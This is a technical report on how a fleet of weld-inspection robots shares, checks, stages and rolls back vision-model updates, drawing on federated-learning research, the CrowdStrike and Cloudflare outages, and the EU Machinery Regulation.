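Marcjan, Wilk-Kołodziejczyk and Corizzo (2026), in *InCLAD*, trained nine detectors on one type of product after another, using five public collections of industrial images. Later training lowered the AUROC on earlier products by an average of 8.8 percentage points without countermeasures and 2.7 points with them. On one collection of three products, the losses were 28.9 and 4.6 points, respectively.

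Six of the detectors used replay as the countermeasure, mixing stored images of earlier products into the new training. The other three kept a separate record of each product's normal appearance. With these countermeasures, the average AUROC still varied with the order of the products, from 76.4% when the easiest came first to 70.8% when the hardest did.

These figures probably overstate the risk for the welding fleet, because moving to a new product is a bigger change than adding one crack to a familiar weld. Weatherly and Lin studied gradual changes to a single product. When colours changed, PatchCore with replay improved by 4.3 points on the earlier stages. Their own method forgot nothing in that test because it never changes the network's weights and stores a separate memory for each stage. Two of the other methods they tested also showed little forgetting, but only because they had little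 accuracy to lose. Their AUROCs were near 50%, which is about chance level, so a low forgetting score is informative only alongside accuracy.

The solar-panel system of He and colleagues shows that a detector can learn new defect types and still detect the old ones. On one collection of images, its average score for the types it had trained on stayed high and almost flat as new types were added. On another, the score fell from 87.5 to about 52 as the system learned harder types, then recovered to 74.9. The rarest type there, a star-shaped crack, was about a tenth as common as the rarest type in the first collection, and one round of training wasn't enough to learn it. One round may not be enough for a new weld crack with 42 photographs either.

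Replay requires someone to have kept the old images. *Continual-MEGA* (2025) points out that defects are so rare that a factory may be unable to collect the same patterns again. In a fleet, the images may also be at another plant. For example, a certain kind of pore might occur only at plant 3, on 12 welds a day. A robot at plant 1 that retrains on the new crack has no images of these pores to replay. If its new model catches all six cracked welds a day but misses half the welds with pores, the fleet gains six detections and loses six, but a test on plant 1's images would show only the gain.

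Federated learning gives some protection against a faulty update because plant 3 keeps training on its own images of pores in every round. There is no such protection when one robot's model is simply copied to the rest.

### One plant's camera fault in every robot

A smeared lens or failing lamp changes the photographs at one plant. If a robot there retrains on them, its weights adapt to the fault. Merging spreads this adaptation in the same way as useful knowledge of a new crack. The merged model takes on a twelfth of the adaptation in the first round and has about 82% of it after 20 rounds if the fault persists and nothing in the other robots' images counteracts it.

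*ASMR* (2025) distinguishes unreliable contributors, which have broken devices or faulty image acquisition, from malicious ones. It warns that corrupted updates may not disrupt training immediately but can have a large effect over time. Models also differ in how much corruption they tolerate. In *Beyond Parameter Space* (2026), a model that reads handwriting withstood a good deal of random noise in the updates, while one that finds tumours in tissue images was much more sensitive. A plant therefore can't assume that its model will tolerate a fault because another model did.

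*FedAgain* (2026) tested image faults directly. The researchers gave between 10% and 50% of contributors images with noise, blur or altered contrast, in experiments that included three collections of kidney-stone photographs. Their method gives each contributor a trust score:

*T* = 1 / (*E* × *D* + *ε*)

*E* is the current shared model's error on the contributor's own validation images, *D* is how far training then moves the contributor's weights, and *ε* is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A contributor with a smeared lens should have a high *E* and a large *D*, so its update counts for less. The paper reports better results on kidney stones than with central training or separate training at each site.

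*Impact of Labeling Inaccuracy and Image Noise on Tooth Segmentation* (2025) found that a contributor with bad labels could be identified by its training error, which stayed above the others'. Excluding it improved results slightly. This method takes little computation and needs no images on the server, but it detects only faults that raise training error. A robot that labels every cracked weld as good may have a low training error, because its labels agree with what its model already predicts.

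### Averages, medians and the useful outlier

A faulty robot can do damage far out of proportion to its share of the updates, because a single value can move an average by any amount. If four robots report changes of 0.10, 0.11, 0.12 and 5.0 to the same weight, the mean is 1.33, more than ten times any of the other three values. The median, halfway between the two middle values, is 0.115. Whatever the fourth robot reports, the median stays between 0.105 and 0.115.

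A faulty update might come from a transmission fault or from someone who wants the model to fail. Hostile updates are harder to detect because an attacker can design them to pass the expected checks. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of robot security, describe how the effects of a tampered model can spread through a robot's other components and eventually cause unsafe physical behaviour.

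Several merging rules limit the influence of extreme updates. A trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values for each weight and averages the rest. Krum selects the single update closest to its neighbours. Clipping keeps every update but limits how far each one can shift the result. In the example, capping each change at 0.2 would give a mean of 0.13.

A median also blocks a correct change when only one robot makes it. In the earlier crack example, where one robot in twelve raised a weight from 0.2 to 0.8, repeated averaging could slowly spread the change, but a median leaves the shared weight at 0.2 however many rounds the fleet runs. The full change would get through only once seven of the twelve robots had photographs of the crack, and by then many cracked welds would have left the plants.

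FedAgain's trust score has the same drawback. If the affected robot's validation images include the crack, the shared model does badly on them, and training changes the weights more than it does at other robots. If the error *E* and the weight change *D* are both twice as high as elsewhere, the robot's share of the merge falls from 8.3% to 2.2%.

In *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, Malkani (2026) measured these trade-offs in 54,214 training runs on medical data from four to six hospitals or regions. (A "Byzantine" contributor is one that may behave arbitrarily.) One dataset contained skin images from six centres, the largest of which held 53.4% of the training images. For each centre, Malkani ran the training with that centre hostile and again with it left out, to distinguish the damage caused by the attack from the effect of losing the centre's honest data.

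| Merging rule, skin images | Accuracy with all centres honest | Points lost without the largest centre's data | Further points lost if it attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 49.6% | 10.6 | 8.5 |
| Average weighted by number of images | 54.8% | 15.9 | 17.6 |
| Median | 44.3% | 7.5 | 3.8 |
| Clipping | 49.4% | 10.4 | 2.9 |
| Median weighted by number of images | 48.9% | 11.4 | 25.1 |

When nobody attacked, the plain median lowered accuracy by 5.3 points, while clipping barely lowered it. Clipping also limited the attack at least as well, so it seems the better choice for a small fleet. It would also keep part of the crack robot's change instead of discarding it. However, *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) shows that clipping can give biased results when sites differ greatly and many updates are outliers.

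The last row of the table shows how a defence can backfire. A weighted median takes the value at which the running total of weights passes half. The largest centre held more than half the weight by itself, so its update became the merged model every time and the other five centres had practically no influence. A welding plant that supplies most of the fleet's images would have the same control over the merged model.

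Sites with more unusual updates lose more influence. In Malkani's heart-disease data, the plain median cut the smallest hospital's influence to 49% of an equal share. In the skin images, it cut the largest centre's influence by about the same proportion. *Practical Validity Conditions for Byzantine-Tolerant Federated Learning* (2026) warns that removing outliers can lower a model's quality when sites' data differ. *ProDiGy* (2025) explains that such differences also make harmful updates harder to distinguish from honest ones.

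An update that stays within the normal spread can also get past a median. Malkani tested one such attack on the heart-disease data. The worst-served honest hospital lost 9.5 points under the median but was hardly affected under a plain average.

These defences also assume that most contributors are sound. A median of updates from twelve robots can withstand five faulty ones, but robots in one plant share lamps, steel and a network, so their faults aren't independent. If the twelve robots are split evenly across three plants, a fault that affects two plants corrupts eight updates, and the median follows the faulty majority.

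### What a server can check and what a peer can check

A server without images can measure how far one update's weights are from the others', but this distance poorly predicts how a model will behave. Two models with very different weights can give the same results, while a small change to certain weights can make a model miss a crack. A robot that receives an update directly from another robot can test it on its own labelled photographs.

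In *Don't Reach for the Stars*, Konstantin and Mukhopadhyay (2025) present a peer-to-peer method in which each participant tests an incoming model and its own on local validation images. It compares their accuracy, their certainty, and how well that certainty matches the results, then merges only the models that agree closely enough with its own. Konstantin and Mukhopadhyay tested the method with eight participants that read handwriting and with five hospitals that classify tissue images as tumour or normal. In these tests, faulty participants sent updates with added noise, reversed updates or random weights.

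Up to seven of the eight participants and four of the five were faulty. The new method was the only one compared that stayed stable in every case on both tasks. A median can't stay stable when most contributors are faulty, but a participant with good local images doesn't need a majority to agree with it. Two other peer-to-peer methods, which compared weights instead of verdicts, were less reliable. The benefit therefore seems to come from testing behaviour on labelled images, and a server could get much of it by sending each update to several robots and collecting their counts of missed defects.

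Local testing could also let robots accept an update for recognizing the new crack, whereas a server using a median would discard the change. A robot without photographs of the crack could accept the update because it would give nearly the same verdicts on familiar welds. If the robot then averaged the update with many others, though, it would still dilute the new skill.

A robot checking a peer's update can find only the faults that its own test images reveal. The faults in Konstantin and Mukhopadhyay's experiments were large, but an update that misses one rare type of pore would pass at any robot that has no photographs of such pores. A robot that sees 10 familiar defects a day needs weeks to build a test set that can reveal a small decline in performance. A robot with a dirty lens may also reject a good update and accept an update from a robot with the same problem.

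### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

A computer security failure shows what can happen when updates are distributed faster than they are checked. CrowdStrike makes Falcon, software that monitors computers for signs of attack, and regularly updates it with small files that describe new threats. The company released one such update for Windows computers at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). More than 8 million Windows systems went into reboot loops, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*.

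CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a definition for this type of file that listed 21 pieces of information, when Falcon supplied only 20. The mismatch had existed since February but caused no trouble, because the test files and earlier releases accepted any value in the 21st place, so Falcon never read it. One of the new entries on 19 July required a specific value there. Falcon tried to read a 21st item that didn't exist, and Windows crashed.

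Several checks could have stopped the file. The 12 automated test cases all accepted any value in the 21st place. A separate validation program was written on the assumption that Falcon would supply 21 items. CrowdStrike had stress-tested an early file of this type but didn't repeat the test for each later one. It also sent out the new file without a staged release, which would have exposed the fault on a small number of computers first. Ten days later, about 99% of the Windows installations were online again.

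Some of this applies closely to vision models. CrowdStrike classed the file as configuration data, not code. New Windows versions of Falcon go through a Microsoft certification programme, but threat files can change Falcon's behaviour between versions. Weights are also data that change what a program does, so a factory that reviews new robot software but lets new weights through automatically has a similar gap. CrowdStrike's tests also left out the one case that mattered, like a weld test set without the new crack, and a run of successful releases made the omission look harmless.

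CrowdStrike prepared and released the faulty file centrally, which is partly why it reached so many computers so quickly. The case therefore doesn't show that central control prevents bad updates. Peer-to-peer sharing might have spread a fault more slowly, but nobody would have had a complete list of affected machines.

The comparison with CrowdStrike fails in other respects. CrowdStrike could fix its fault exactly, by supplying the missing item and making Falcon check the number of items before reading them, but no such check can guarantee that a vision model recognises every crack. The crash also had the same cause on every computer, whereas a bad vision update may do harm only where the steel or lighting looks a certain way.

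Unlike a crashed computer, a robot with a bad vision model keeps sorting welds, so the fault is less obvious. If an update raises the fleet's miss rate from 2% to 10%, the robots correctly reject 108 defective welds a day instead of about 118. If they also reject 1% of good welds, total rejects fall from about 356 to 347. That total typically varies by about 19 from day to day by chance, so the drop would be too small to detect in one day's figures, and a manager who did notice it might conclude that the welding had improved. If the plants X-rayed a random tenth of the passed welds, they would find about six missed defects in five days, compared with one before the update. Another 54 defective welds would have gone through in that time.

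## Staged release and rollback

In a staged release, a few robots load an update first, and the rest follow only if those do well. An unnoticed fault does less damage when only a few robots run the update. If the update turns out to be bad, operators roll the robots back to an earlier accepted version. Loading the old weights can take only minutes, but it doesn't address the welds that the bad model has already passed.

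### Which robots go first

Cloudflare, which handles web traffic for other companies' sites, extended staged release to small data files after one caused a failure across its network. One of its systems uses a machine-learning model to judge whether a visitor is a person or a program. Every few minutes, the whole network receives a new file that lists the model's inputs. On 18 November 2025, a database change filled this file with duplicate entries, according to Cloudflare (2025). The file exceeded a size limit, and the software that routes traffic failed.

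Cloudflare's *Code Orange* reports that the company now releases such files in waves, with automatic health checks that restore the old version if something goes wrong. In one system, non-paying customers receive changes first, and the most critical customers receive them more slowly. That system started more than 50 releases in one week, so staged updates can still be frequent.

A plant can start the trial where a mistake would do the least harm, such as at a robot whose welds get a second inspection. It can also keep the trial robots' seats in the warehouse until the trial ends, which a company handling live web traffic can't do. Including one robot from each plant tests the update under different lamps and on different batches of steel. The first group should also include the robot whose welds have the new crack, because the current model misses all six of that robot's cracked welds each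 day.

### How long the trial runs and what halts it

A crash shows up within minutes. A doubling of the false-reject rate from 1% to 2% is noticeable within a day, because one robot's daily false rejects rise from about 20 to 40. Missed defects take much longer to count because finding them requires X-rays or another independent check.

Suppose three robots run the update for five days, and the plants X-ray every weld those robots pass. The robots will encounter about 150 familiar defects. At the usual miss rate of 2%, they will miss three on average, so the car-seat maker decides to halt the release if they miss seven or more.

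| Update's true miss rate | Average misses in the trial | Chance that the trial halts the release |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3 | 3% |
| 5% | 7.5 | 63% |
| 10% | 15 | 99% |

The trial almost always stops an update that misses 10% of defects, but an update that misses 5% passes more than a third of the time. Shadow running would make the comparison more sensitive.

A rare defect may not appear during the trial. If a certain kind of pore occurs on one weld a day across the whole fleet, three robots have a 29% chance of seeing none in five days. They would need 12 days for a 95% chance of seeing at least one, and one pore is too few to estimate the miss rate. If the pore occurs only at plant 3, a trial at plant 1 could run for a year and provide no evidence about it.

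Delaying an update can also let defects through. If a bad batch of steel reaches all three plants and each of the twelve robots starts to see six cracked welds a day, the old model passes all 72. During a five-day trial on three robots, the other nine would pass 270 cracked welds. An update that caught every crack would reduce the total number of missed defects even if it missed 60% of the familiar defects. In such an emergency, the plants should shorten the trial or have people inspect the other robots' welds until it ends.

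### Signatures and version records

Before loading an update, a robot should check that the file is the one the sender released. The sender calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anything in the file changes, and signs it with a secret key. The robot recalculates the hash and checks the signature with the matching public key. Uptane, a framework for securing vehicle software updates, works this way. In the Uptane standard, the signed information includes each file's hash and size, and other signed records identify the valid keys and the files that belong to the same release. Uptane's *Best Practices* also advise carmakers to try updates on reserved vehicles before releasing them.

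A signature shows who released a file and that nobody has altered it since, but not whether the model finds cracks. A robot with a smeared lens can produce a valid signature for a bad update. In peer-to-peer averaging, each merge produces new weights that no earlier signature covers, so each robot has to sign its own merged model and list the versions that went into it.

Each robot also needs a record of every model it has run:

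| Entry | Example | Use in a rollback |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | 42, with the hash of its weights | Identifies the exact weights |
| Parent versions | 41 and an update from robot 7 | Finds models that descend from a bad one |
| Training sites | Plants 1 and 3 | Finds models that learned from a faulty camera |
| Threshold | 0.50 | Restores the cut-off that belongs to the weights |
| Camera settings | Exposure of 4 milliseconds | Restores the kind of image the model learned from |
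| Time of activation | 4 March, 06:10 | Links each weld to the model that judged it |

The record has to include each robot's past versions as well as its current one. In 2026, Tesla recalled cars because one software version could leave the rear camera image blank for up to 11 seconds, according to Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Correct Loss of Back Up Camera Feed*. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V283* covers cars that "are or were operating with" that version. A plant needs the same kind of list because if a robot ran a bad model on Tuesday and a good one on Wednesday, the plant still has to recheck Tuesday's welds.

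CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written with eight other agencies, gives similar advice to operators of critical infrastructure. It recommends an inventory of AI components, logs of their inputs and outputs, and a "known good state" that operators can restore. These records can be wrong if the machines that write them are faulty or compromised. Uptane warns that an attacker who controls a vehicle computer's keys can send false reports of what the computer has installed.

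### A rollback, step by step

Suppose version 41 misses 2% of familiar defects, its replacement, version 42, misses 5%, and the whole fleet has been running version 42 for two days.

1. **Detect the fault.** Staff compare missed defects by model version, since a comparison by date can mislead if robots switched at different times. During the Cloudflare outage, the system at first produced sometimes good and sometimes bad files, so the network kept recovering and failing again. Engineers initially suspected an attack.
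2. **Stop further sharing.** Operators pause training, merging and copying before they restore anything. Otherwise the next merge could bring the bad weights back. Cloudflare stopped producing and distributing new files before it sent out an old one.
3. **Find the affected robots.** The search covers every robot that has run version 42 or any model descended from it.
4. **Restore the model and its settings together.** If version 41 used a threshold of 0.50 and version 42 uses 0.70, restoring only the weights would make version 41 pass every defect it scores between those values.
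5. **Test the restored robots.** A camera may have moved since version 41 last ran, so each robot needs a check on its current hardware. Cloudflare tested the old file before distributing it widely. The main failure ended six minutes after that test, but the last services took until 17:06, more than two and a half hours longer.
6. **Recheck the parts already passed.** This can take far longer than the other steps combined.

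Rolling back only some of the robots is sometimes better than rolling back all of them. If version 42 also catches the new crack, it finds six cracked welds a day at the affected robot and misses only 0.3 more of the familiar defects there. A full rollback would prevent 3.6 extra misses a day across the fleet, but six cracks a day would be missed again. The plants would do better to roll back the other eleven robots and keep version 42 on the affected one, without letting that robot share its weights, until a better update is ready.

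### Why the old model needs a new version number

A robot may refuse to roll back to version 41 because update systems often reject older versions. Otherwise, an attacker could send an old, correctly signed file that has a known weakness. MITRE's *MID-030* recommends blocking older firmware once a device has confirmed that the new firmware works. Uptane rejects signed release information whose version number is lower than before, and any file whose release counter is lower than the installed one's.

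The plant can return to version 41 by reissuing its weights as version 43. The weights and their hash stay the same, but the signed release information is new and has a higher version number. The record should name version 41 as the parent so that nobody mistakes version 43 for a newly trained model.

Under Uptane's preferred procedure, raising an old file's release counter requires keys that are stored offline. This is slower, but it prevents an attacker who has taken over only the online server from raising the counter. A plant that might need a rollback at night should therefore decide in advance who can access those keys.

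Some systems allow limited downgrades. Trusted Firmware-M's *Rollback protection in TF-M secure boot* describes a security counter that is separate from the version number. Developers raise the counter only when a release fixes a security flaw, and a device accepts an older version if that version's counter matches the current one. This suits vision models, since an update can miss more pores without involving a security flaw.

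During a staged release, a fleet could wait until the trial ends before its robots start refusing the old model, so they can return to it if the trial fails. Espressif's *Rollback and Anti-Rollback* describes a similar approach for chip firmware. The chips can test a new version and return to the previous one if the test fails. They raise the minimum accepted version only after marking the new firmware as valid.

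This protection can also block legitimate updates. In *Failed to update Director metadata*, a thread on Toradex's support forum, a respondent suspects that devices refused an update because someone had set them up again as new devices.

### Rechecking the welds

In two days, the fleet inspected 48,000 welds, of which 240 had familiar defects. Version 42 missed 12 of these and version 41 would have missed about 5, so about 7 extra defective welds passed inspection. Restoring version 41 does not recover those welds, because they are already in seats, and some of those seats may be in cars.

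The number grows with the time it takes to find the fault:

| Time until detection | Extra defects passed, all twelve robots | Extra defects passed, three trial robots |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 7 | 2 |
| 14 days | 50 | 13 |
| 30 days | 108 | 27 |

Detecting the problem within two days would be quick, because X-raying a random tenth of passed welds would turn up only about one missed defect in that time. Factories can overlook much more obvious inspection failures for longer. Quartz (2026) reports that an automated scanning tool at a Tesla factory failed to detect missing weight labels for nearly six months, and Tesla recalled 14,575 cars.

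After the rollback, the plants have about 47,300 passed welds to recheck. X-raying all of them would be the most thorough option, but running version 41 on the stored photographs would be cheaper. Version 41 misses about 5 of the 240 defects, so it should flag at least 7 of the 12 that version 42 missed. It will also flag up to about 480 good welds, assuming a false-reject rate of 1%. Inspectors would then X-ray fewer than 500 welds and bring the number of missed defects back to its usual level. The check is less reliable if the camera settings changed along with the model.

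This only works if the plants keep the photographs. At the resolution of Bosch's needle station, storing one uncompressed photograph per weld for the two days would take about 63 gigabytes, and the photographs could stay on site.

Once seats have left the plant, the manufacturer has to know which cars contain them. Toyota's RAV4 recall covered only four cars. Kelley Blue Book's *Four 2025 Toyota RAV4 SUVs Recalled Over Seat Bracket Welds* reports that the welding station was faulty during part of one shift, shorter than the four days in Toyota's filing. In the much larger Sienna recall, correcting the welding setting couldn't repair rails that the supplier had already made. Dealers have to replace the second-row seat rails, according to Vehicle Safety Recalls' *Improperly welded second-row seat rails* (2025).

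### Rolling back without a server

When robots average their weights directly with each other, the fleet may have no single last good version to roll back to. Suppose robot A loads a bad update on Monday and averages its weights with robot B, and B averages with robot C on Tuesday. C's model now contains part of the bad update, even though C never exchanged weights with A.

Staff can use parent records to find every model derived from the bad version. They list the models that have it as a parent, then the models that have those as parents, and continue until they find no more. Robots A and B can return to their weights from Sunday, and C to its weights from Monday. But these may be three different models, and each needs its own test. Giving all three robots one well-tested model is simpler, although they lose any adaptation to their own cameras.

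A robot that was offline during the rollback can undo it. Suppose eleven robots have a restored value of 0.2 for some weight, and the twelfth returns with a bad value of 0.8. If they resume averaging without further training, all twelve approach 0.25. One such return may do little harm under averaging, but if the fleet shares by copying, the robot could pass its complete model to others.

To prevent this, the fleet needs a signed list of withdrawn versions. Robots should exchange the list before they exchange weights, and refuse any model that is on the list or descends from one that is. The list should expire after, say, a day, so a robot that has been offline for a week can't share anything until it has a current one. Uptane also puts expiry times on its signed release information. Someone has to hold the key that signs the list, so even a fleet that trains without a server needs some central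 authority to withdraw a model reliably.

### Removing one site's contribution

Withdrawing every model built on a bad update can also discard weeks of useful training from other plants. Federated unlearning is meant to remove only one contributor's influence. Much of the research on it is motivated by privacy laws that let people have their data deleted, but a plant could use the same methods after a robot has trained on images from a smeared lens.

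Subtracting the faulty robot's update works only until the next round. After that, the other robots have trained from weights that contained it, so their own updates depend on it. *PrivEraserVerify* (2026) calls the updates "intertwined". *Forgetting to Witness* (2026) notes that the straightforward solution is to retrain without the unwanted data.

Storing updates can shorten retraining. *Client-Verifiable and Efficient Federated Unlearning in Low-Altitude Wireless Networks* (2026) describes an earlier method that recalibrates the model using updates kept on the server, and PrivEraserVerify saves space by keeping only selected updates. A twelve-robot fleet could keep them all, since 20 rounds would take up 24 gigabytes if each update were 100 megabytes. If one robot's lens became dirty in round 15, the server could restart from the weights at the end of round 14 and repeat six rounds instead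 of all 20.

Removing a participant's data from trained models is harder without a central server. Wu, Tao and colleagues tested a method with ten participants in *Certified Unlearning in Decentralized Federated Learning* (2026). The participant that wants its data removed estimates how the weights would have differed without that data, adds random noise, and sends this correction through the network. Every participant applies a tenth of the correction, and one round of ordinary training follows. The process took about 97% less time than retraining.

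The loss of accuracy depended on the task. Wu and colleagues removed 10% of each participant's images and compared the resulting model with a fully retrained one. On small pictures of clothing, accuracy was 84.4%, against 84.2% after retraining. On harder photographs of animals and vehicles, it was 55.3%, against 59.0%. It was 45.1%, against 51.7%, when participants had different mixes of images. Inspection images from different plants may resemble that last case.

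The method's mathematical guarantee covers only convex problems, in which any solution better than all nearby ones is also the best overall. Training a deep vision network is not a convex problem. The method also assumes that repeated exchanges have spread each participant's influence evenly, which may not be true two days after a bad update.

*Fully Decentralized Certified Unlearning* (Lamri and Maniatakos, 2025) tested the removal of deliberately harmful data. One of ten participants trained on 1,000 images with a backdoor, a hidden pattern that makes the model give the attacker's chosen answer. To remove the backdoor, participants pass the model among themselves at random. Most of them train it normally, but the one with the bad images adjusts the weights to make the model worse at reproducing the backdoor. The backdoor's success rate fell from over 90% to about 10%, roughly the rate of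 random guessing, and accuracy on normal images stayed close to that of a retrained model.

After ordinary further training without the poisoned images, the backdoor still worked 18% of the time on handwritten digits and 25–30% on photographs. But in another test, which left out the added noise and limits on weight changes that the privacy guarantee requires, ordinary training was slower but ended up about level with the new method. A plant that needs a working model but no privacy guarantee may therefore gain little from the more complicated method. The experiments covered only one faulty participant, a fixed network and mostly similar data at each site.

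It is hard to show that removal has worked. *Forgetting to Witness* points out that a backdoor test confirms only that the model has forgotten the backdoor. *Federated Unlearning in Edge Networks* (2026) warns that methods without access to the original images rely on indirect signals and may leave some influence behind. *EFU* (2025) notes that existing methods can't guarantee that a server will carry out a removal request, and *Towards Verifiable Federated Unlearning* (2025) lists who should verify the removal as an open question.

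The plant mainly needs to know whether the corrected model finds defects, and it can measure this on labelled welds. It should treat the corrected model as a new update, with its own version number, tests and staged release.

### When no accepted model is available

Sometimes a plant has no accepted model to restore. The old version may not have been trained to inspect the part now on the line, or it may fail its test after the rollback. The Cloudflare systems now fall back on the last working configuration where they can. Otherwise they carry on without the failed component or stop, whichever does less harm. For its bot detection, Cloudflare chose to keep traffic flowing.

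Letting a robot pass every part would be wrong for seat welds, because 10 familiar defects a day would get through instead of 0.2. It might be reasonable for cosmetic scratches, where stopping the line costs more than a few scratched covers.

A station can also start passing everything by accident. During the November outage, Cloudflare's older software gave all traffic a bot score of zero instead of returning errors, so customers who blocked bots also blocked many legitimate visitors. If an inspection model fails to load and the software fills in a defect score of zero, which means a good part, the station will pass every weld and appear to be working normally. The station should stop when a score is missing.

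People can take over some of the inspection. At 10 seconds per weld, checking one robot's 2,000 welds takes about five and a half hours, which one inspector could do in a shift. The whole fleet would need about 67 hours a day. Some welds would still need X-rays, because inspectors can't see inside the joint. The factory can also keep an imperfect model running and hold every seat it passes until a better model or a person has checked it. Production can then continue until storage space runs out.

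CISA recommends deciding in advance when to return to conventional automation or manual work, and warns that operators who depend on AI can lose the skills this requires. Practice helps them keep those skills. In April 2026, Cloudflare held an emergency drill with more than 200 staff, after setting up backup access to 18 services that might otherwise be unreachable in an outage. A plant should likewise keep the last accepted model on each robot so that staff can restore it when the network is down.

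A robot arm with no accepted guidance model should stop, because a later inspection can't undo a collision. If the missing model is the one that detects people, the arm should stay still until a fence, light curtain or other independent device protects everyone who could come within its reach.

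## What the law requires when a machine's model changes

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, has specific rules for machines that learn, unlike the 2006 directive it replaces. Manufacturers have most of the duties and must meet them before they sell a machine or put it into service. If the car-seat maker bought its twelve robots under the old directive, it can keep using them. The new rules affect it mainly when it buys new robots or changes an old one so much that the law treats the company as the manufacturer.

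### Which models need an outside assessment

For most machinery, including ordinary industrial robots, the manufacturer assesses its own product, signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark. Annex I of the regulation lists the exceptions. Products in Part A always need an independent assessor, called a notified body. Two of the six categories in Part A cover machine learning, but only in systems that perform safety functions and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". One category is for safety components sold separately, and the other is for systems built into a machine.

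If a robot arm includes a person detector that learns, the robot's maker needs an outside assessment of the detector, but not of the whole robot. Notified bodies have adopted this position in the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs) related to Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2026).

The manufacturer can choose to have a notified body examine a representative design, approve and monitor its quality system, or check each machine individually. Examining a design suits frequent retraining poorly, because the manufacturer has to report later changes that may affect compliance and get them approved. New weights for a person detector could easily be such a change. Approving the quality system may work better, because the notified body then looks at how the manufacturer trains, tests and releases its models.

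### Whether a fixed model is "self-evolving"

Most trained models in use have fixed weights. The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", and whether the term covers these models determines how many manufacturers need a notified body.

Intertek (2025), a certification firm, reads "self-evolving" broadly. It argues that a model adapts during training, so a person detector is self-evolving even if its weights never change after sale. On this reading, almost any trained network that performs a safety function needs an outside assessment. Intertek sells assurance services for AI and machinery, so it stands to gain from the broad reading. It refers to "expert interpretations" but names no expert and cites no article of the regulation.

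The regulation gives the broad reading some support. The recitals, which explain the lawmakers' reasons, mention opacity and dependence on data among the features that make these systems risky, and a fixed network is also opaque and dependent on data. Article 6 also allows a product with a serious inherent risk to go into Part A if methods for assessing the risks of a new technology are uncertain, and that uncertainty remains after training ends.

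The technical requirements support a narrower reading, in which only models that change after sale are self-evolving. Manufacturers must assess hazards that they can foresee, at the time of sale, as an "intended evolution" of the machine's behaviour, so that evolution must happen later. Other provisions restrict the changes a machine makes during its "learning phase", and these would have little purpose if the weights were frozen. Courts have not had a chance to rule on the question because the regulation doesn't apply yet.

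The dispute currently makes little practical difference for a person detector sold as a separate product. Part B of Annex I covers protective devices that detect people, whether or not they use machine learning. Their manufacturers can avoid using a notified body only if they follow harmonised standards (European technical standards that the Commission has officially referenced) that cover every relevant requirement. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French body that follows occupational risks in Europe, reports that no harmonised standards on AI are available under the regulation yet. The manufacturer of a separate AI detector therefore needs an outside assessment on either reading. The dispute matters more for detectors that a robot maker builds in, because Part B has no matching category for embedded systems.

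A fleet can also fall between the two readings. For example, a person detector might keep the same weights all day until a program retrains it at night. Its behaviour changes after sale without anyone deciding on the change, so it is probably self-evolving even in the narrow sense. If engineers train each new version and approve it before release, the change looks more like an ordinary software update. Central review could therefore affect a model's legal category.

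The European Commission is writing a guide to the regulation, but the part on AI isn't finished. In November 2026, IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reported that an expert group had endorsed four chapters, including one on cybersecurity. The group writing the guide had not yet fully approved the draft on AI-based safety functions. According to the draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), the Commission confirmed that even finished chapters won't be binding. In a discussion of seat belts at the same meeting, member states noted that courts would follow the legal text.

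### What a machine may learn to change

Annex III contains the regulation's essential health and safety requirements. Section 1.2.1, on control systems, bars the machine and its operators from changing settings or rules in ways that could lead to a hazardous situation, including while the machine is learning. It doesn't ban learning itself. The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment.

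The word "could" makes this strict for a person detector, because almost any retraining could make the model miss someone. One solution is to let learning add stops but never remove them. For example, a robot could have a fixed detector and a learning one, and stop whenever either detects a person. A bad update to the learning detector might then cause needless stops, but it couldn't cancel a stop triggered by the fixed one. The fixed detector would have to be good enough by itself, so adding the learning one would not be a reason to let the arm move closer to people.

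The legal requirements for model changes cover more than safety functions, including a guidance model whose new weights could make the robot's arm hit someone. A hazard is much less likely if the protective devices already cover every movement the arm can make. The requirements have little effect on a model that only sorts welds.

Two further rules apply to control systems with self-evolving behaviour that work with some autonomy. Such a system must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space. For example, a robot that inspects seat rails could learn a better camera angle, but not start carrying rails to the next station. People must also be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe. The regulation doesn't prescribe a method, so stopping the robot and rolling back its model might be enough. Rolling back the model is harder in a fleet that averages weights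 without a server.

Section 1.2.6 adds that a lost or restored network connection must not lead to a hazardous situation. A robot that loses its connection while downloading a new person detector should therefore keep the complete old model or stop, and never run a mixture of the old and new models.

### Protection against corruption, and the records a machine must keep

Section 1.1.9 requires manufacturers to design machines so that connecting another device, which could be a robot that sends weights, doesn't lead to a hazardous situation, whether the connection is direct or remote. Manufacturers must also identify the software and data critical to meeting the safety requirements, and protect them against accidental or intentional corruption. The weights of a person detector should count as critical, since they determine whether the arm stops.

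Signed updates help meet this duty. Section 1.2.1 separately covers models that are correctly signed but faulty, because errors in a control system's logic must not lead to hazardous situations either.

The two sections also require records:

| Record | What it covers | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Installed software | Software the machine needs to operate safely | Available at all times |
| Evidence of changes | Interventions in the software and changes to it or its configuration | No period given |
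| Version log | Versions of safety software uploaded after sale, and data on interventions | Five years after the upload |
| Decision record | Data on the safety decisions of software-based safety systems in self-evolving machines | One year |

The law requires evidence of legitimate changes as well as tampering, and the requirement isn't limited to safety software. Read literally, it would cover new weights for a weld-inspection model. But a general principle in Annex III limits each requirement to machines that have the corresponding hazard, so a model that only sorts welds is probably exempt. Even if the model is exempt, the plant needs a record of its versions for rollbacks.

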